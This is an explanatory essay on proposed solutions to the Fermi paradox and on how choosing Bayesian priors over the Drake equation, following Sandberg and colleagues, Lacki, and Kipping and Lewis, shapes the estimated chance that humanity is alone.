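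Forgan tested this defence in a 2016 simulation. He placed civilizations at random in a ring around the Galaxy's centre and gave each one a starting date and a lifetime. A new civilization joined an older one's group only if light from the older one could have reached it before it became technological, so that it developed already knowing the older one's rules. Otherwise it founded its own group. He ran each combination of settings thirty times and counted the groups. A single group would be a "Galactic Club" that could agree to maintain a zoo, while several would be "Galactic Cliques" with different customs.

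Forgan usually got cliques. When civilizations lasted about 100,000 years and typically arose about a million years apart, the number of groups fell to about three and stayed there, even with more than 1,000 civilizations. When they typically arose 100 million years apart, nearly every civilization was on its own unless there were more than 300. With 500 civilizations, a single club formed only if they lasted at least 250,000 years on average. Forgan concluded overall that a single club would require all civilizations to last much longer than a million years and to arise close together in time. One very old civilization could not unite the Galaxy by itself, which counts directly against Hair, who needed a long gap after the first civilization.

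The simulation covers only the customs civilizations start with. Forgan accepts that cliques could later agree on a common rule or be forced to adopt one, and that the Earth might lie inside the territory of a single clique that avoids contact. A local zoo of this kind needs far less agreement, but the clique would still have to keep outsiders away. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) relays the objection that enforcement could mean armed conflict with trespassers, on a large scale if they control many star systems. The blog's author still favours the zoo hypothesis, but concludes that if it is right, other intelligent species are very unlikely to live near us.

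Ćirković also objects that the zoo hypothesis makes no testable predictions, because a sufficiently powerful civilization could hide from any search. Crawford suggests a partial test, which is to look for fragments of unusual alloys in lunar soil. Spacefaring civilizations would produce debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, into interstellar space. Even a strict quarantine might not keep them out of the Solar System. Finding such fragments would show that other civilizations had existed, but failing to find them would be little evidence against a zoo run by a single civilization that left little debris.

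### Rare life, rare minds

Rarity easily passes the reliability test because it doesn't depend on many civilizations all behaving alike. The standard version comes from *Rare Earth* (2000), in which Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee argued that microbes are probably common but complex life needs an unusual combination of conditions. These include a suitable distance from the star, a large moon to steady the planet's axis, a giant planet to deflect comets, and enough radioactive elements to drive plate tectonics. If each condition is unlikely and they are independent, the combination is very rare.

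Both parts of that argument can be disputed. Ćirković cites simulations by Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones in which a giant planet like Jupiter often increased the number of impacts instead of shielding the inner planets. He also thinks it is misleading to ask what would happen to the Earth without Jupiter, because the two formed as parts of one system. Without Jupiter, there might have been no Earth, or a planet different in many other ways. The conditions may therefore not be independent, in which case multiplying their probabilities could give a result that is far too small.

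A more recent version keeps only two of the conditions. In *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, Stern and Gerya (2024) argue that advanced life needs both continents and oceans, as well as long-lasting plate tectonics. They estimate that between 0.02 and 1 per cent of planets with life meet the first condition and fewer than 17 per cent meet the second. With these factors in the Drake equation, their upper limits for the number of communicating civilizations range from 0.006 to 100,000. We would almost certainly be alone at the low end, but at the high end rarity would explain very little and the silence would need another cause as well.

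Intelligence might also arise often and then fade. Karl Schroeder developed this idea in his novel *Permanence*, following a hint by the palaeontologist David Raup. On this view, tool-making intelligence is an adaptation like any other, so species lose it once conditions change and it is no longer useful. Ćirković objects that technological species may stop evolving by natural selection, and that their engineering works could outlast them.

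He makes a stranger objection to extreme rarity. Suppose someone claims that life arose naturally here, although its chance of arising on a suitable planet was 10<sup>-100</sup>. Nobody can be that sure that there was no supernatural cause, so a creationist could reply that a miracle is more plausible. The objection doesn't apply to Ward and Brownlee's view of the origin of life, which they consider easy, but it may apply to their view of the origin of intelligence. It is much weaker if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, because even a very improbable event would then happen somewhere, and any observers it produced would find themselves there.

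### Catastrophes

Nuclear war is the oldest catastrophe on the list, and *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (2026) tries to estimate how long civilizations survive it under particular institutions. Ćirković adds the misuse of biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and permanent totalitarian rule, which might leave a civilization alive but uninterested in the outside world. Any of these would have to happen separately on each planet.

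Collapse would be more uniform if it followed from a general law of growth. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, argue that civilizations grow faster as they get larger, so crises arrive at ever shorter intervals until there is no time to solve one before the next. They conclude that almost all civilizations then collapse or deliberately give up growth. *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* (2024), a published reply, questions whether those are almost always the only outcomes and argues that Wong and Bartlett underestimate the chance of continued growth with occasional reorganization. The reply has the stronger case because, by the arithmetic above, a small fraction of civilizations that kept growing would be enough to fill the sky.

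Some natural catastrophes can affect many planets at once. The physicist James Annis suggested that gamma-ray bursts once sterilized planets so often that life across much of the Galaxy kept having to restart. Wright and colleagues explain that many bursts come from massive, short-lived stars, so they should have become rarer as the Galaxy formed fewer stars. On this view, life has only recently had enough time between bursts to produce civilizations. Few or no civilizations would be billions of years older than ours, and many might be appearing at about the same time as ours. Ćirković calls this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing, and finds it attractive partly because it gives radio searches a better chance. He concedes that some old planets might have escaped by luck, and even one old civilization could have sent ships or probes everywhere.

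The deadly probes hypothesis avoids that gap. It proposes that one early civilization built self-replicating machines that destroy other civilizations, either on purpose or because a copying error changed their behaviour. Because the machines multiply and spread, a single accident could wipe out civilizations across the Galaxy. The astrophysicist David Brin concluded in 1983 that this was one of only two hypotheses that agreed with both observation and non-exclusivity. It must still explain why humans have been broadcasting for about a century and nothing has come to stop us. Its supporters must suppose that the probes have not noticed us yet or are still on their way.

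### Slow, limited or unattractive expansion

Civilizations might survive for a long time without filling the Galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, point out that people expect rapid colonization because human populations have grown exponentially. If exponential growth can't last, civilizations either grow slowly or collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum allow that a civilization could have colonized the whole Galaxy and then collapsed, leaving traces that nobody has found.

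A civilization that fills a sphere can add volume only at its surface, so its population cannot keep growing exponentially. Colin McInnes called this limit the "light cage". At a radius of 300 light-years, a frontier moving at the speed of light adds 1 per cent to the volume each year, and the percentage falls as the sphere gets larger. Beyond that radius, a population that keeps growing by 1 per cent a year must outrun its resources. Population growth therefore has to slow down, but Hart's settlers could still spread across the Galaxy at a constant speed, with nearly static populations behind the frontier.

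In other proposals, expansion is pointless. Ćirković and Robert Bradbury suggested that advanced civilizations, probably made up of machines by then, would move to the Galaxy's cold outer rim, where computers can run more efficiently. Ćirković admits that this assumes most of them would value efficiency above all else. The astrophysicist Sergei Popov proposed in 2026 that civilizations will hand major decisions to AI, which would see little sense in expanding for prestige or romance.

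Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, accepts that AI would change the reasons for expanding but doubts that it would remove them all. Machines could still be worth sending for science, for safety, or to preserve a record of life. He calculates that accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to a hundredth of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather in several hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would reach every star within about 100 light-years. He argues that some civilizations would do this, given how little energy it takes, and concludes that civilizations capable of it probably never arose within reach of us, either because civilizations are rare or because they fail early.

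### Grading the list

In *The Great Silence*, Ćirković (2018) grades thirty-six hypotheses from A to F, and half receive a D or an F. His favourites include deadly probes (B+), the phase transition (B) and Stanisław Lem's "new cosmogony" (B), in which civilizations billions of years old have become indistinguishable from the laws of physics. He gives a C to the "galactic stomach ache", in which civilizations decline because they have removed all stress from their lives. The highest grade, an A−, goes to the "Gaian window", in which only a few Earth-like planets ever develop stable feedback between life and climate, because changes in the star, the atmosphere and the crust create narrow, nearly lethal bottlenecks.

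The Gaian window belongs to the rare-Earth family, which fits poorly with Ćirković's earlier view that giving up gradualism does the least damage, and with Wright's impression that rare-Earth answers had lost almost all credibility in the book. Damien Broderick (2019), in his review *The Great Silence*, praised the book but found the grades "rather subjective". According to CERN Courier's *The Great Silence* (2018), Ćirković rates answers by how fully they would solve the paradox. Such a grade is more like a likelihood than a posterior, because a hypothesis could explain everything we see and still be very improbable.

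The CERN Courier reviewer found that each answer sounded crazy, incredibly unlikely or insufficient in isolation. Wright's main complaint was that the answers many SETI researchers favour were missing, and he offered two. One is that nearly complete Dyson spheres (swarms of collectors capturing most of a star's light) are rare for practical reasons. The other is that the Galaxy is not silent, but we have hardly listened. He also wanted more use of the social sciences, because many of the thirty-six answers depend on how societies behave.

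### Two recent attempts to shorten the list

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo…*, reduce the possible answers to two. Either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch argue by elimination. If civilizations had been common at any time in the Galaxy's history, they would have had billions of years to take over the Earth. None did, and only a deliberate policy could have protected it for so long. Continued exploration, they think, might show within half a century which answer is right.

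In his 2026 paper, Crawford weakens one of the two options, the zoo hypothesis. He sees no reason why civilizations would all keep the rules of the zoo if they were common, so this hypothesis also seems incompatible with large numbers of them. That leaves the possibility that civilizations are rare, with or without a few secretive neighbours, and Crawford suspects that one or more of the biological steps is very improbable. But this argument is only as strong as the case against limited expansion. If settlements die out and leave large regions empty for long periods, as in the simulations by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, the Earth could have stayed untouched without anyone protecting it.

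The astronomer Robin Corbet defends a middle position in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*. He prefers the least extreme explanation that is physically possible, a preference he calls "radical mundanity". He assumes that technology reaches a plateau well short of Dyson spheres, without any unknown laws of physics, and that a modest number of civilizations have reached it. He puts that number at about 100,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between one civilization and 10 billion, and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary.

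The plateau is well suited to the reliability test because physics is the same for every civilization. If nobody can build a Dyson sphere, it makes no difference how many civilizations would like one. The same limit would make a powerful beacon impractical to run for millions of years. Self-replicating probes are harder to rule out, since they might need only technology slightly better than ours. Corbet supposes that civilizations would fear losing control of their probes, and would get bored after finding a certain number of others at the same level. He acknowledges that this may be the weakest part of his explanation. If there were 100,000 civilizations and one in a thousand were bolder or more curious than the rest, 100 would send probes.

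Corbet also argues that planets of red dwarfs, the most common stars, can't support technological life, because otherwise civilizations would be swarming through the Galaxy. Some independent evidence supports this, such as the stars' violent flares. But Corbet's argument uses the silence to choose this premise, so the same silence can't also count as a successful prediction of the hypothesis. Still, finding a single Dyson sphere or long-lived beacon would refute it.

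### Combining answers

More than one answer could be true. Costa-Leite holds that two hypotheses can be combined if together they don't imply a contradiction. He assumes there are supercivilizations able to control a whole galaxy. Lem's new cosmogony fits that assumption, and so does John Smart's transcension hypothesis, in which advanced civilizations retreat into ever smaller and denser forms until they vanish into something like black holes. The zoo hypothesis is compatible with all of these. The claim that humans are the only intelligent species contradicts the assumption, so it can't be combined with the others.

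This test removes only outright contradictions, and checking the hypotheses in pairs may miss some of those. For example, Costa-Leite states the paradox in three sentences that are inconsistent together, although any two of them are consistent.

Combining answers helps most with reliability. Three possible filters are a rare biological step, self-destruction and a lack of interest in expansion. If each independently stops 99 per cent of the 10,000 civilizations in the earlier example, one filter leaves 100 on average, two leave one, and three leave 0.01. The chance that no civilization gets past the filters is close to zero with one filter, 37 per cent with two and 99 per cent with three.

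Requiring all three filters lowers the prior probability. Suppose someone gives each filter, independently, a one-in-three chance of being real. The probability is 22 per cent that exactly two are real and about 4 per cent that all three are. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives about 0.082 for two filters and 0.037 for three. After seeing an empty sky, this person should think two filters more than twice as probable as three, even though three filters explain the silence much better.

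Adding a second hypothesis to an answer lowers its probability less when the first makes the second more likely. CERN Courier's reviewer noticed such a pair in Ćirković's book. If deadly probes hunt for noisy civilizations, the survivors have good reason to keep quiet. The probability of both is the probability of the probes multiplied by the probability of hiding given the probes, and this second probability could be close to one. Berezin (2018) offers a rougher rule in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, that a theory's power is the number of phenomena it explains divided by the number of assumptions it needs. He thinks most answers do badly by this measure because they use several controversial assumptions to explain a single fact. His rule counts every assumption equally, whereas under Bayes' rule an unlikely assumption lowers a theory's probability much more than a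 likely one does.

A hypothesis can also fit the silence perfectly because it assumes the silence. Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance that other civilizations exist and, before looking at the sky, a 1 per cent chance that all of them would hide if they did. The zoo hypothesis, that they exist and all hide, makes silence certain, but its prior is only 0.5 per cent. If hiding is the only way to go unseen, its posterior is about 1 per cent, and the hypothesis that nobody is there gets the other 99 per cent. A low prior like this is easy to overlook when an answer is vague. Ćirković admits that nobody can say with confidence whether civilizations turning into "something else" would resolve the paradox, because no one has specified what they would become. Supporters can always add that the result would be invisible, but that further assumption needs its own probability.

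## Setting a prior when the inputs are barely known

To judge how much the absence of alien signals should change our beliefs, we need a prior, which here is a probability distribution over N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy in the Drake equation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox comes from using point estimates for the equation's inputs, so they built their prior from ranges of values.

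"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with an invented case. Nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilization arises at a given star, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value in that range equally probable. The obvious point estimate for each is the midpoint, 0.1. Multiplying nine of these gives one in a billion, so the galaxy should hold 100 civilizations. The chance that it holds none is then 3.7 in 10<sup>44</sup>, so finding it empty would be a serious paradox.

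Sandberg and colleagues then drew a random value for each factor from its range, multiplied the nine values, and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45 per cent of the runs.

The two answers differ so much because low products are more common than the midpoints suggest. If three of the nine factors happen to be 0.02 and the other six are 0.1, the expected number of civilizations is only 0.8. To see how often this sort of thing happens, write each factor as 0.2 × U, where U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected number of civilizations is then

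100 billion × 0.2<sup>9</sup> × U<sub>1</sub> × … × U<sub>9</sub> = 51,200 × U<sub>1</sub> × … × U<sub>9</sub>.

Taking minus the natural logarithm turns the product of the nine U's into a sum. Each term, −ln U, exceeds x only when U is below e<sup>−x</sup>, which has probability e<sup>−x</sup>. That makes it an exponential variable with a mean of 1. The sum of nine independent ones follows a gamma distribution, for which

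P(sum > x) = e<sup>−x</sup> × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x<sup>8</sup>/8!).

The expected number of civilizations is below one when the sum exceeds ln 51,200, or about 10.84. According to the formula, the probability of this is 24.6 per cent. The chance of an empty galaxy is slightly lower, at 21.45 per cent, because a galaxy with an expected number of 0.5, for example, still has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one civilization.

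The mean of the expected number is still 100, as the point estimates suggest. But the median is about 9, and the number exceeds 100 in only 18 per cent of cases. A few cases with very large numbers raise the mean.

This result depends on ranges that reach down to zero. If each factor lay between 0.05 and 0.15 instead, the midpoints would be the same, but the chance of an empty galaxy would be well below one in a thousand. The toy case shows that point estimates can create a false paradox, but whether they have done so for the Milky Way depends on how little people know about the real factors.

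### Resampling the published estimates

Sandberg and colleagues first used disagreement among researchers to measure that ignorance. They collected dozens of published estimates of N, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million. N was above 100 in 64 per cent of them, and anyone who took one of those estimates at face value would think an empty galaxy practically impossible.

They then made new estimates of N by picking one published value at random for each factor, usually from a different author each time, and multiplying the values. Over many repetitions the mean was 53 million and the median 100, so the typical result was still optimistic. But the low values spanned more than 30 orders of magnitude. N was below 1 in 30 per cent of the estimates. In 10 per cent it was below 10<sup>−10</sup>, which is low enough for us to be alone in the observable universe.

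"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" checks whether a few extreme entries were responsible for its results by estimating how much they would vary with a different selection of published values. The 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy could have been between 27 and 52 per cent. The 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe could have been between 0.2 and 20 per cent, so that figure depends heavily on a small number of very low estimates.

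Critics traced the lowest values for life and intelligence back to their sources and report that several were not estimates of those factors. One came from Tipler's 1980 paper, where he based it on the absence of alien probes. Using that number in a prior and then updating on the silence would count the same evidence twice.

Combining estimates from different authors causes another difficulty. Sandberg and colleagues note that estimates of n<sub>e</sub>, the number of suitable planets per star, range from below 10<sup>−12</sup> in rare-Earth arguments to above 1 when icy moons are included. Much of this disagreement is about which obstacles belong in n<sub>e</sub> and which in f<sub>l</sub>, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. An author who defines "suitable" strictly may think that life begins easily on the few planets that qualify. Combining that author's n<sub>e</sub> with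 someone else's low f<sub>l</sub> can count the same obstacle twice, while combining that author's high f<sub>l</sub> with a more lenient n<sub>e</sub> can omit it.

These faults make the 30 per cent a poor guide to what anyone should believe. It is better evidence about the researchers, whose own numbers, taken together, don't support the near-certainty that most of their individual calculations imply.

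### The authors' own ranges

For their main model, Sandberg and colleagues chose a spread of belief for each factor themselves.

| Factor | Spread of belief |
|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | Log-uniform from 1 to 100 |
| f<sub>p</sub>, fraction of stars with planets | Log-uniform from 0.1 to 1 |
| n<sub>e</sub>, suitable planets per such star | Log-uniform from 0.1 to 1 |
| f<sub>l</sub>, fraction of those where life begins | Calculated from a log-normal rate (see below) |
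| f<sub>i</sub>, fraction of those with intelligence | Log-uniform from 0.001 to 1 |
| f<sub>c</sub>, fraction of those that become detectable | Log-uniform from 0.01 to 1 |
| L, years for which they stay detectable | Log-uniform from 100 to 10 billion |

With these inputs, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The chance that N is below 1 is 52 per cent, and the chance that it is below 10<sup>−10</sup> is 38 per cent.

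N is an expected number, so a value below 1 does not guarantee that we are alone. Sandberg and colleagues found that, for the resampled estimates, treating "N below 1" as "alone" changed the probability of being alone by only about 1 per cent.

### How often life begins

The abiogenesis term has by far the widest spread. Sandberg and colleagues treat the start of life as a random chemical event that happens at some rate λ per unit of volume and time. If a planet has a volume V of suitable material for a time t, the expected number of starts is λVt, and the probability of at least one is

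f<sub>l</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−λVt</sup>.

The time could be anywhere from 10 million years, if life can begin only during a brief geological phase, to 10 billion years. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, because the right conditions might exist throughout an ocean or only in thin, concentrated films near hot rock.

The rate λ is the most uncertain of the three. If the first working molecules had to form by blind chance, the waiting time would grow exponentially with their size. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with protein folding. A moderately large protein that tried shapes at random would need more than 10<sup>200</sup> times the age of the universe to find its working shape. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured sequences whose chemistry guides them to that shape. Before life began, there was no evolution to favour such molecules, and nobody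 knows whether ordinary chemistry provided a substitute.

Sandberg and colleagues put the combined uncertainty in the three quantities, λVt, at 200 orders of magnitude or more. They represent it with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. The standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, so about 95 per cent of the probability lies within 100 orders of magnitude of the median. They set the median at one start of life per planet, which they consider high and therefore unfavourable to their own argument.

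This is close to a coin toss between life beginning on practically every suitable planet and on practically none. The first happens when λVt is much larger than 1, and the second when it is much smaller. The probability that life begins on between 1 and 99 per cent of suitable planets is only about 2 per cent. If life begins on practically every suitable planet, the other six factors still leave about a 10 per cent chance that N is below 1. If it begins on practically none, the chance is about 94 per cent. The average of the two is the reported 52 per cent.

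The result therefore depends a good deal on the median. Sandberg and colleagues report that raising the median by 10 orders of magnitude has only a minor effect. By the arithmetic above, that increase would reduce the chance that N is below 1 to about 45 per cent. Raising the median by 50 orders of magnitude, a single standard deviation, would reduce the chance to less than a quarter.

The modellers at Lumina and Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, each rebuilt the model and got 48 per cent instead of 52. Lumina's modellers checked the original code but didn't find the reason. The likely cause is a difference in units. In Lumina's version the standard deviation is 50 on the natural-logarithm scale, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude. Working through the table with 22 orders of magnitude gives 48 per cent, and with 50 orders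 of magnitude gives 52. The narrower spread also explains why Baak and Snoek get a 26 per cent probability that we are alone in the observable universe, instead of 38.

### Does the method favour an empty galaxy?

Critics of the paper mostly accept the toy case but object to the real inputs. One objection is that several factors in the Drake equation are fractions, which can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so admitting more uncertainty tends to lower N much further than it can raise it. The critics give the example of chemists discovering that life could use genetic systems other than DNA. Life would then have more ways to begin, but in this model the discovery could justify a wider range for f<sub>l</sub> and so make other civilizations seem less likely.

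The lopsidedness is real, because fractions can't exceed 1. The log-normal also limits the effect, because it applies to the number of starts per planet, which can be far above 1. As long as the median stays at one start per planet, the chance that N is below 1 can't exceed about 55 per cent, however much uncertainty is added. But as the genetic example shows, new routes to life should move the centre of the range upwards as well as widen it, and a modeller who only widens it will get a result that is too pessimistic.

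The critics also complain that the abiogenesis term, f<sub>l</sub>, determines the whole result. Sandberg and colleagues partly agree. When they set the other six factors to the most optimistic values in the literature, with no uncertainty, f<sub>l</sub> alone produced a 41 per cent chance that N is below 1 and a 32 per cent chance that it is below 10<sup>−10</sup>. They see this as a sign that the result is robust, but it also means that anyone who rejects their treatment of f<sub>l</sub> has little reason to accept the rest of their argument.

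If f<sub>l</sub> is log-uniform from 0.01 to 1 and everything else in the table stays the same, the chance that N is below 1 drops to about 20 per cent. The lowest possible value of N is then 10<sup>−7</sup>, so the chance that it is below 10<sup>−10</sup> drops from 38 per cent to zero. Critics who also count habitable moons and make a few other changes, such as allowing civilizations to last somewhat longer, put the chance that N is below 1 at about 6 per cent.

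A minimum of 0.01 needs support too. The critics base it mainly on how soon life appeared on Earth, but the strength of that evidence is disputed. Nobody has demonstrated a chemical route from simple molecules to self-copying ones that would succeed on one suitable planet in a hundred. Nor does any measurement or theory yield a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That figure relies on a calculation about random search, which does not describe how real proteins fold and may not describe how life began. The evidence justifies a range that includes extremely rare life, but it does not determine how much probability to assign to that possibility.

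### Factors that depend on one another

The main model treats its uncertainties about the seven factors as independent. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* explains that most of the factors are conditional probabilities. For instance, f<sub>i</sub> is the probability of intelligence on a planet that already has life. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even when each step depends on the one before. But if learning that life begins easily would make someone more optimistic about intelligence, that person's uncertainties about the two factors are not independent, and drawing their values separately misrepresents what the person believes.

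If all nine factors in the toy case have the same unknown value between 0 and 0.2, both extremes become more probable. The mean number of civilizations rises from 100 to 5,120 because the high values now occur together. The low values also occur together, so the chance that the expected number is below one rises from 24.6 to 30 per cent.

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, divided the path to a civilization visible across the universe into three steps: the start of life, the rise of technology like ours, and expansion beyond that. They suggest that the probabilities of these steps may be correlated, because the universe might be generally good or generally bad at producing complexity. With independent priors, finding primitive life elsewhere lowered their estimate for the last step. When they made all three probabilities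 equal, the same discovery raised it. They consider the equal-probability prior too extreme to be a very good choice, but they proved that the discovery still raises the estimate if a small amount of the independent uniform prior is mixed in.

Sandberg and colleagues respond that they tested two sources of correlation, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found modest effects. Those tests concern events that affect neighbouring planets together, whereas Verendel and Häggström worry about a common cause behind several factors. Even so, a common cause would barely change the 52 per cent. Because f<sub>l</sub> behaves like a coin toss, linking the other factors to it would raise the high values of N and lower the low ones, and the chance that N is below 1 would stay near a half. Dependence matters much more for working out which factor is the small one.

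### Starting from less

The physicist Max Tegmark avoided the separate factors. In his 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe*, he gave the distance to our nearest independent neighbours a log-uniform prior, so that 10<sup>30</sup> metres is as probable as 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>40</sup>. If nobody else lives in our galaxy, the distance is more than about 10<sup>21</sup> metres, and the edge of the observable universe is at about 10<sup>27</sup> metres. Only six orders of magnitude lie between the two, and there is no limit to how many lie beyond, so Tegmark concluded that we are probably alone in the observable universe.

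A log-uniform range still needs an upper limit, and the answer again depends on that choice. The chance of neighbours within the observable universe would be 50 per cent if Tegmark's range stopped at 10<sup>33</sup> metres, but about 6 per cent if it stopped at 10<sup>127</sup> metres.

Physics offers a lower bound on the probability, but *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) shows that using it makes matters worse. The observable universe has a finite number of possible states, which suggests that the probability of intelligence arising on a planet is at least about one in 10 to the power 10<sup>122</sup>. A log-uniform prior over that whole range makes the chance of other intelligent life in the observable universe about 10<sup>−122</sup>. No discovery could then convince someone who held this prior that aliens exist, because fraud or hallucination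 would always be a more probable explanation.

Lacki's remedy is to set the prior on the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If each condition has an even chance of holding, 10 conditions give a probability of about one in a thousand, and 100 give about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Estimates of the number range from a few among optimists to thousands among pessimists, so Lacki treats every order of magnitude as equally probable. Since the number of conditions is proportional to the logarithm of the probability, this prior is uniform in the logarithm of that logarithm.

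The exact scale is ln(1 − ln P), where P is the probability that intelligence arises on a planet. It starts at 0, where P is 1, and ends at about 22.1, a limit Lacki derives from the number of possible genome sequences. The observable universe has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> rocky planets, so intelligence is likely to exist elsewhere in it only if P is greater than roughly 1 in 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Those values of P run from 0 to 3.9 on the scale, or about 18 per cent of its length, so Lacki estimates an 18 per cent chance that there is intelligence elsewhere in the observable universe. Other choices for the smallest possible P, and for how many opportunities a planet offers, give estimates from 1.4 to 47 per cent.

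Lacki also tested whether evidence could persuade someone who held the log log prior. He imagined a survey of 10 billion planets that reports one civilization, and set the smallest possible P at one in 10 to the power 10<sup>100</sup>. By his formula, this person would be about 95 per cent confident in the detection if the chance of a false report were one in 100,000, and about 15 per cent confident if it were one in 1,000. Someone with a log-uniform prior over the same range would dismiss the report even if the chance of a false report were one in 10<sup>90</sup>.

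That makes Lacki's prior much more usable than the one it replaces, but the probability it gives rises strangely slowly with the number of planets. For 10 billion planets, a plausible number for a single galaxy, the formula gives a 14 per cent chance that other intelligent life exists. The observable universe has about 50 billion times as many planets, yet this adds only four percentage points. Anyone who accepts this prior has already given up the intuition behind the Fermi paradox, that so many planets must have produced somebody else.

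A person can also try to be neutral about what a search will find. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) examines the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior (which favours values near 0 and 1), two standard ways to express ignorance about a fraction. In its model of a search for life, neither prior makes every possible number of detections equally probable. The paper's workaround is a "uniform-outcomes" prior that does, but a person who adopts it is no longer neutral about the fraction itself.

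### Nearly empty or nearly full

In *Do SETI optimists have a fine tuning problem*, the astronomers David Kipping and Geraint Lewis use this kind of reasoning to argue against the hope of finding extraterrestrial intelligence. They start from a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone is about to test whether an unknown chemical dissolves in a row of beakers of water. That person should expect it to dissolve in nearly all the beakers or in almost none. It would dissolve in about half only if conditions were so close to the threshold for dissolving that small differences between the beakers decided the outcome. Kipping and Lewis think we should likewise expect life to arise on nearly all similar planets or on almost none.

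They support this with the ratio discussed earlier, between the rates at which civilizations arise and die out. If r is that ratio, and a civilization can arise only in an empty place, the occupied fraction settles at

F = r ÷ (1 + r).

With a log-uniform prior on r from one in a million to a million, F has only a 16 per cent chance of being between 10 and 90 per cent.

Kipping and Lewis reject a nearly full cosmos because surveys have found nobody and Earth had no civilization for most of its history, which leaves low values of r. Present surveys cover roughly 1,000 to 10,000 targets, so F must be well above one in 10,000 for them to have a good chance of success. Optimists must therefore hope that r lies between about one in 10,000 and 1, although it could be smaller by any amount. Extending a survey may not help much. If r were 10<sup>−30</sup>, going from 10,000 stars to all 100 billion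 in the Galaxy would make success ten million times more likely, but the chance would still be only 10<sup>−19</sup>.

How much of a coincidence the optimists need depends on how low r could be. If the range ends at 10<sup>−12</sup>, their four orders of magnitude make up a third of what remains, which is not much of a coincidence. If it ends at 10<sup>−100</sup>, they make up 4 per cent. The same unsettled lower limit was a problem for Tegmark's prior. The argument also applies only to people who expect present surveys to succeed. Someone who just believes that other civilizations exist somewhere in the Galaxy needs r to be above about 10<sup>−11</sup>, which allows eleven orders of magnitude instead of four. Corbet's 100,000 civilizations, for example, would occupy one star in a million.

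Kipping and Lewis describe some ways to avoid their pessimistic conclusion. The number of civilizations might not have reached a balance, perhaps because one is still spreading, though we would then have to be living in the fairly short period before it arrives everywhere. Or civilizations might be rare but fill large regions once they appear, but then we must have evolved somewhere they had not yet reached. Kipping and Lewis aren't pessimistic about simple life, because a universe full of microbes would be consistent with everything astronomers have seen.

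The argument also assumes that a full cosmos would be full of observers. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) considers "infections" that leave no observers in the regions they fill. In that case, we can't reject the full end of the range because our neighbourhood looks empty, and the reasoning has to start from the fact that we exist.

### Which conclusions survive a change of prior

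The table compares the chances of being alone under different priors. The fifth row and the galactic figure for Lacki's prior come from applying the formulas above to new inputs.

| Prior | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, resampled | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| The same, with the spread for abiogenesis cut to 22 orders of magnitude | 48% | 26% |
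| Only abiogenesis uncertain, other factors at their most optimistic | 41% | 32% |
| Abiogenesis log-uniform from 0.01 to 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Lacki's log log prior | 86% | 82% |

Lacki's figures concern whether intelligence has ever arisen elsewhere, while the others concern civilizations that are detectable now, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Still, the chance of being alone in the Galaxy is at least 20 per cent in every row, and about 6 per cent under the critics' most favourable assumptions. Even 6 per cent is far more than the 3.7 in 10<sup>44</sup> that follows from point estimates giving 100 civilizations. Such certainty would require a well-supported lower limit for every factor, and nobody has one for abiogenesis.

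The stronger claim, that we may well be alone in the observable universe, is not robust. Its probability ranges from zero to 82 per cent in the table, and exceeds 98 per cent with Lacki's most pessimistic limit. It also depends on whether we count our own existence as evidence. Baak and Snoek find that doing so, a step they admit is disputed, reduces their probability from 26 per cent to 2.4, while their figure for the Galaxy falls only from 48 to 32. Sandberg and colleagues use the silence to update their prior and then draw a conclusion about human survival, so any error in the prior affects both steps. Verendel and Häggström point out that most sciences have either independent evidence to support the prior or enough data to overwhelm it eventually. The Fermi question has neither, which calls for particular caution.

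A low chance of contact doesn't require enormous uncertainty about abiogenesis. In the simulation by Spahn and Teufl, the average time a planet takes to produce life ranges over only four orders of magnitude, from 1 million to 10 billion years. The median probability of having received a signal from within 500 light-years was still below 0.213 when between 10 and 60 per cent of stars had a habitable planet. Whether a signal would have reached us is a narrower question than whether anyone exists, and the average lifetime of civilizations in the model is at most 10,000 years.

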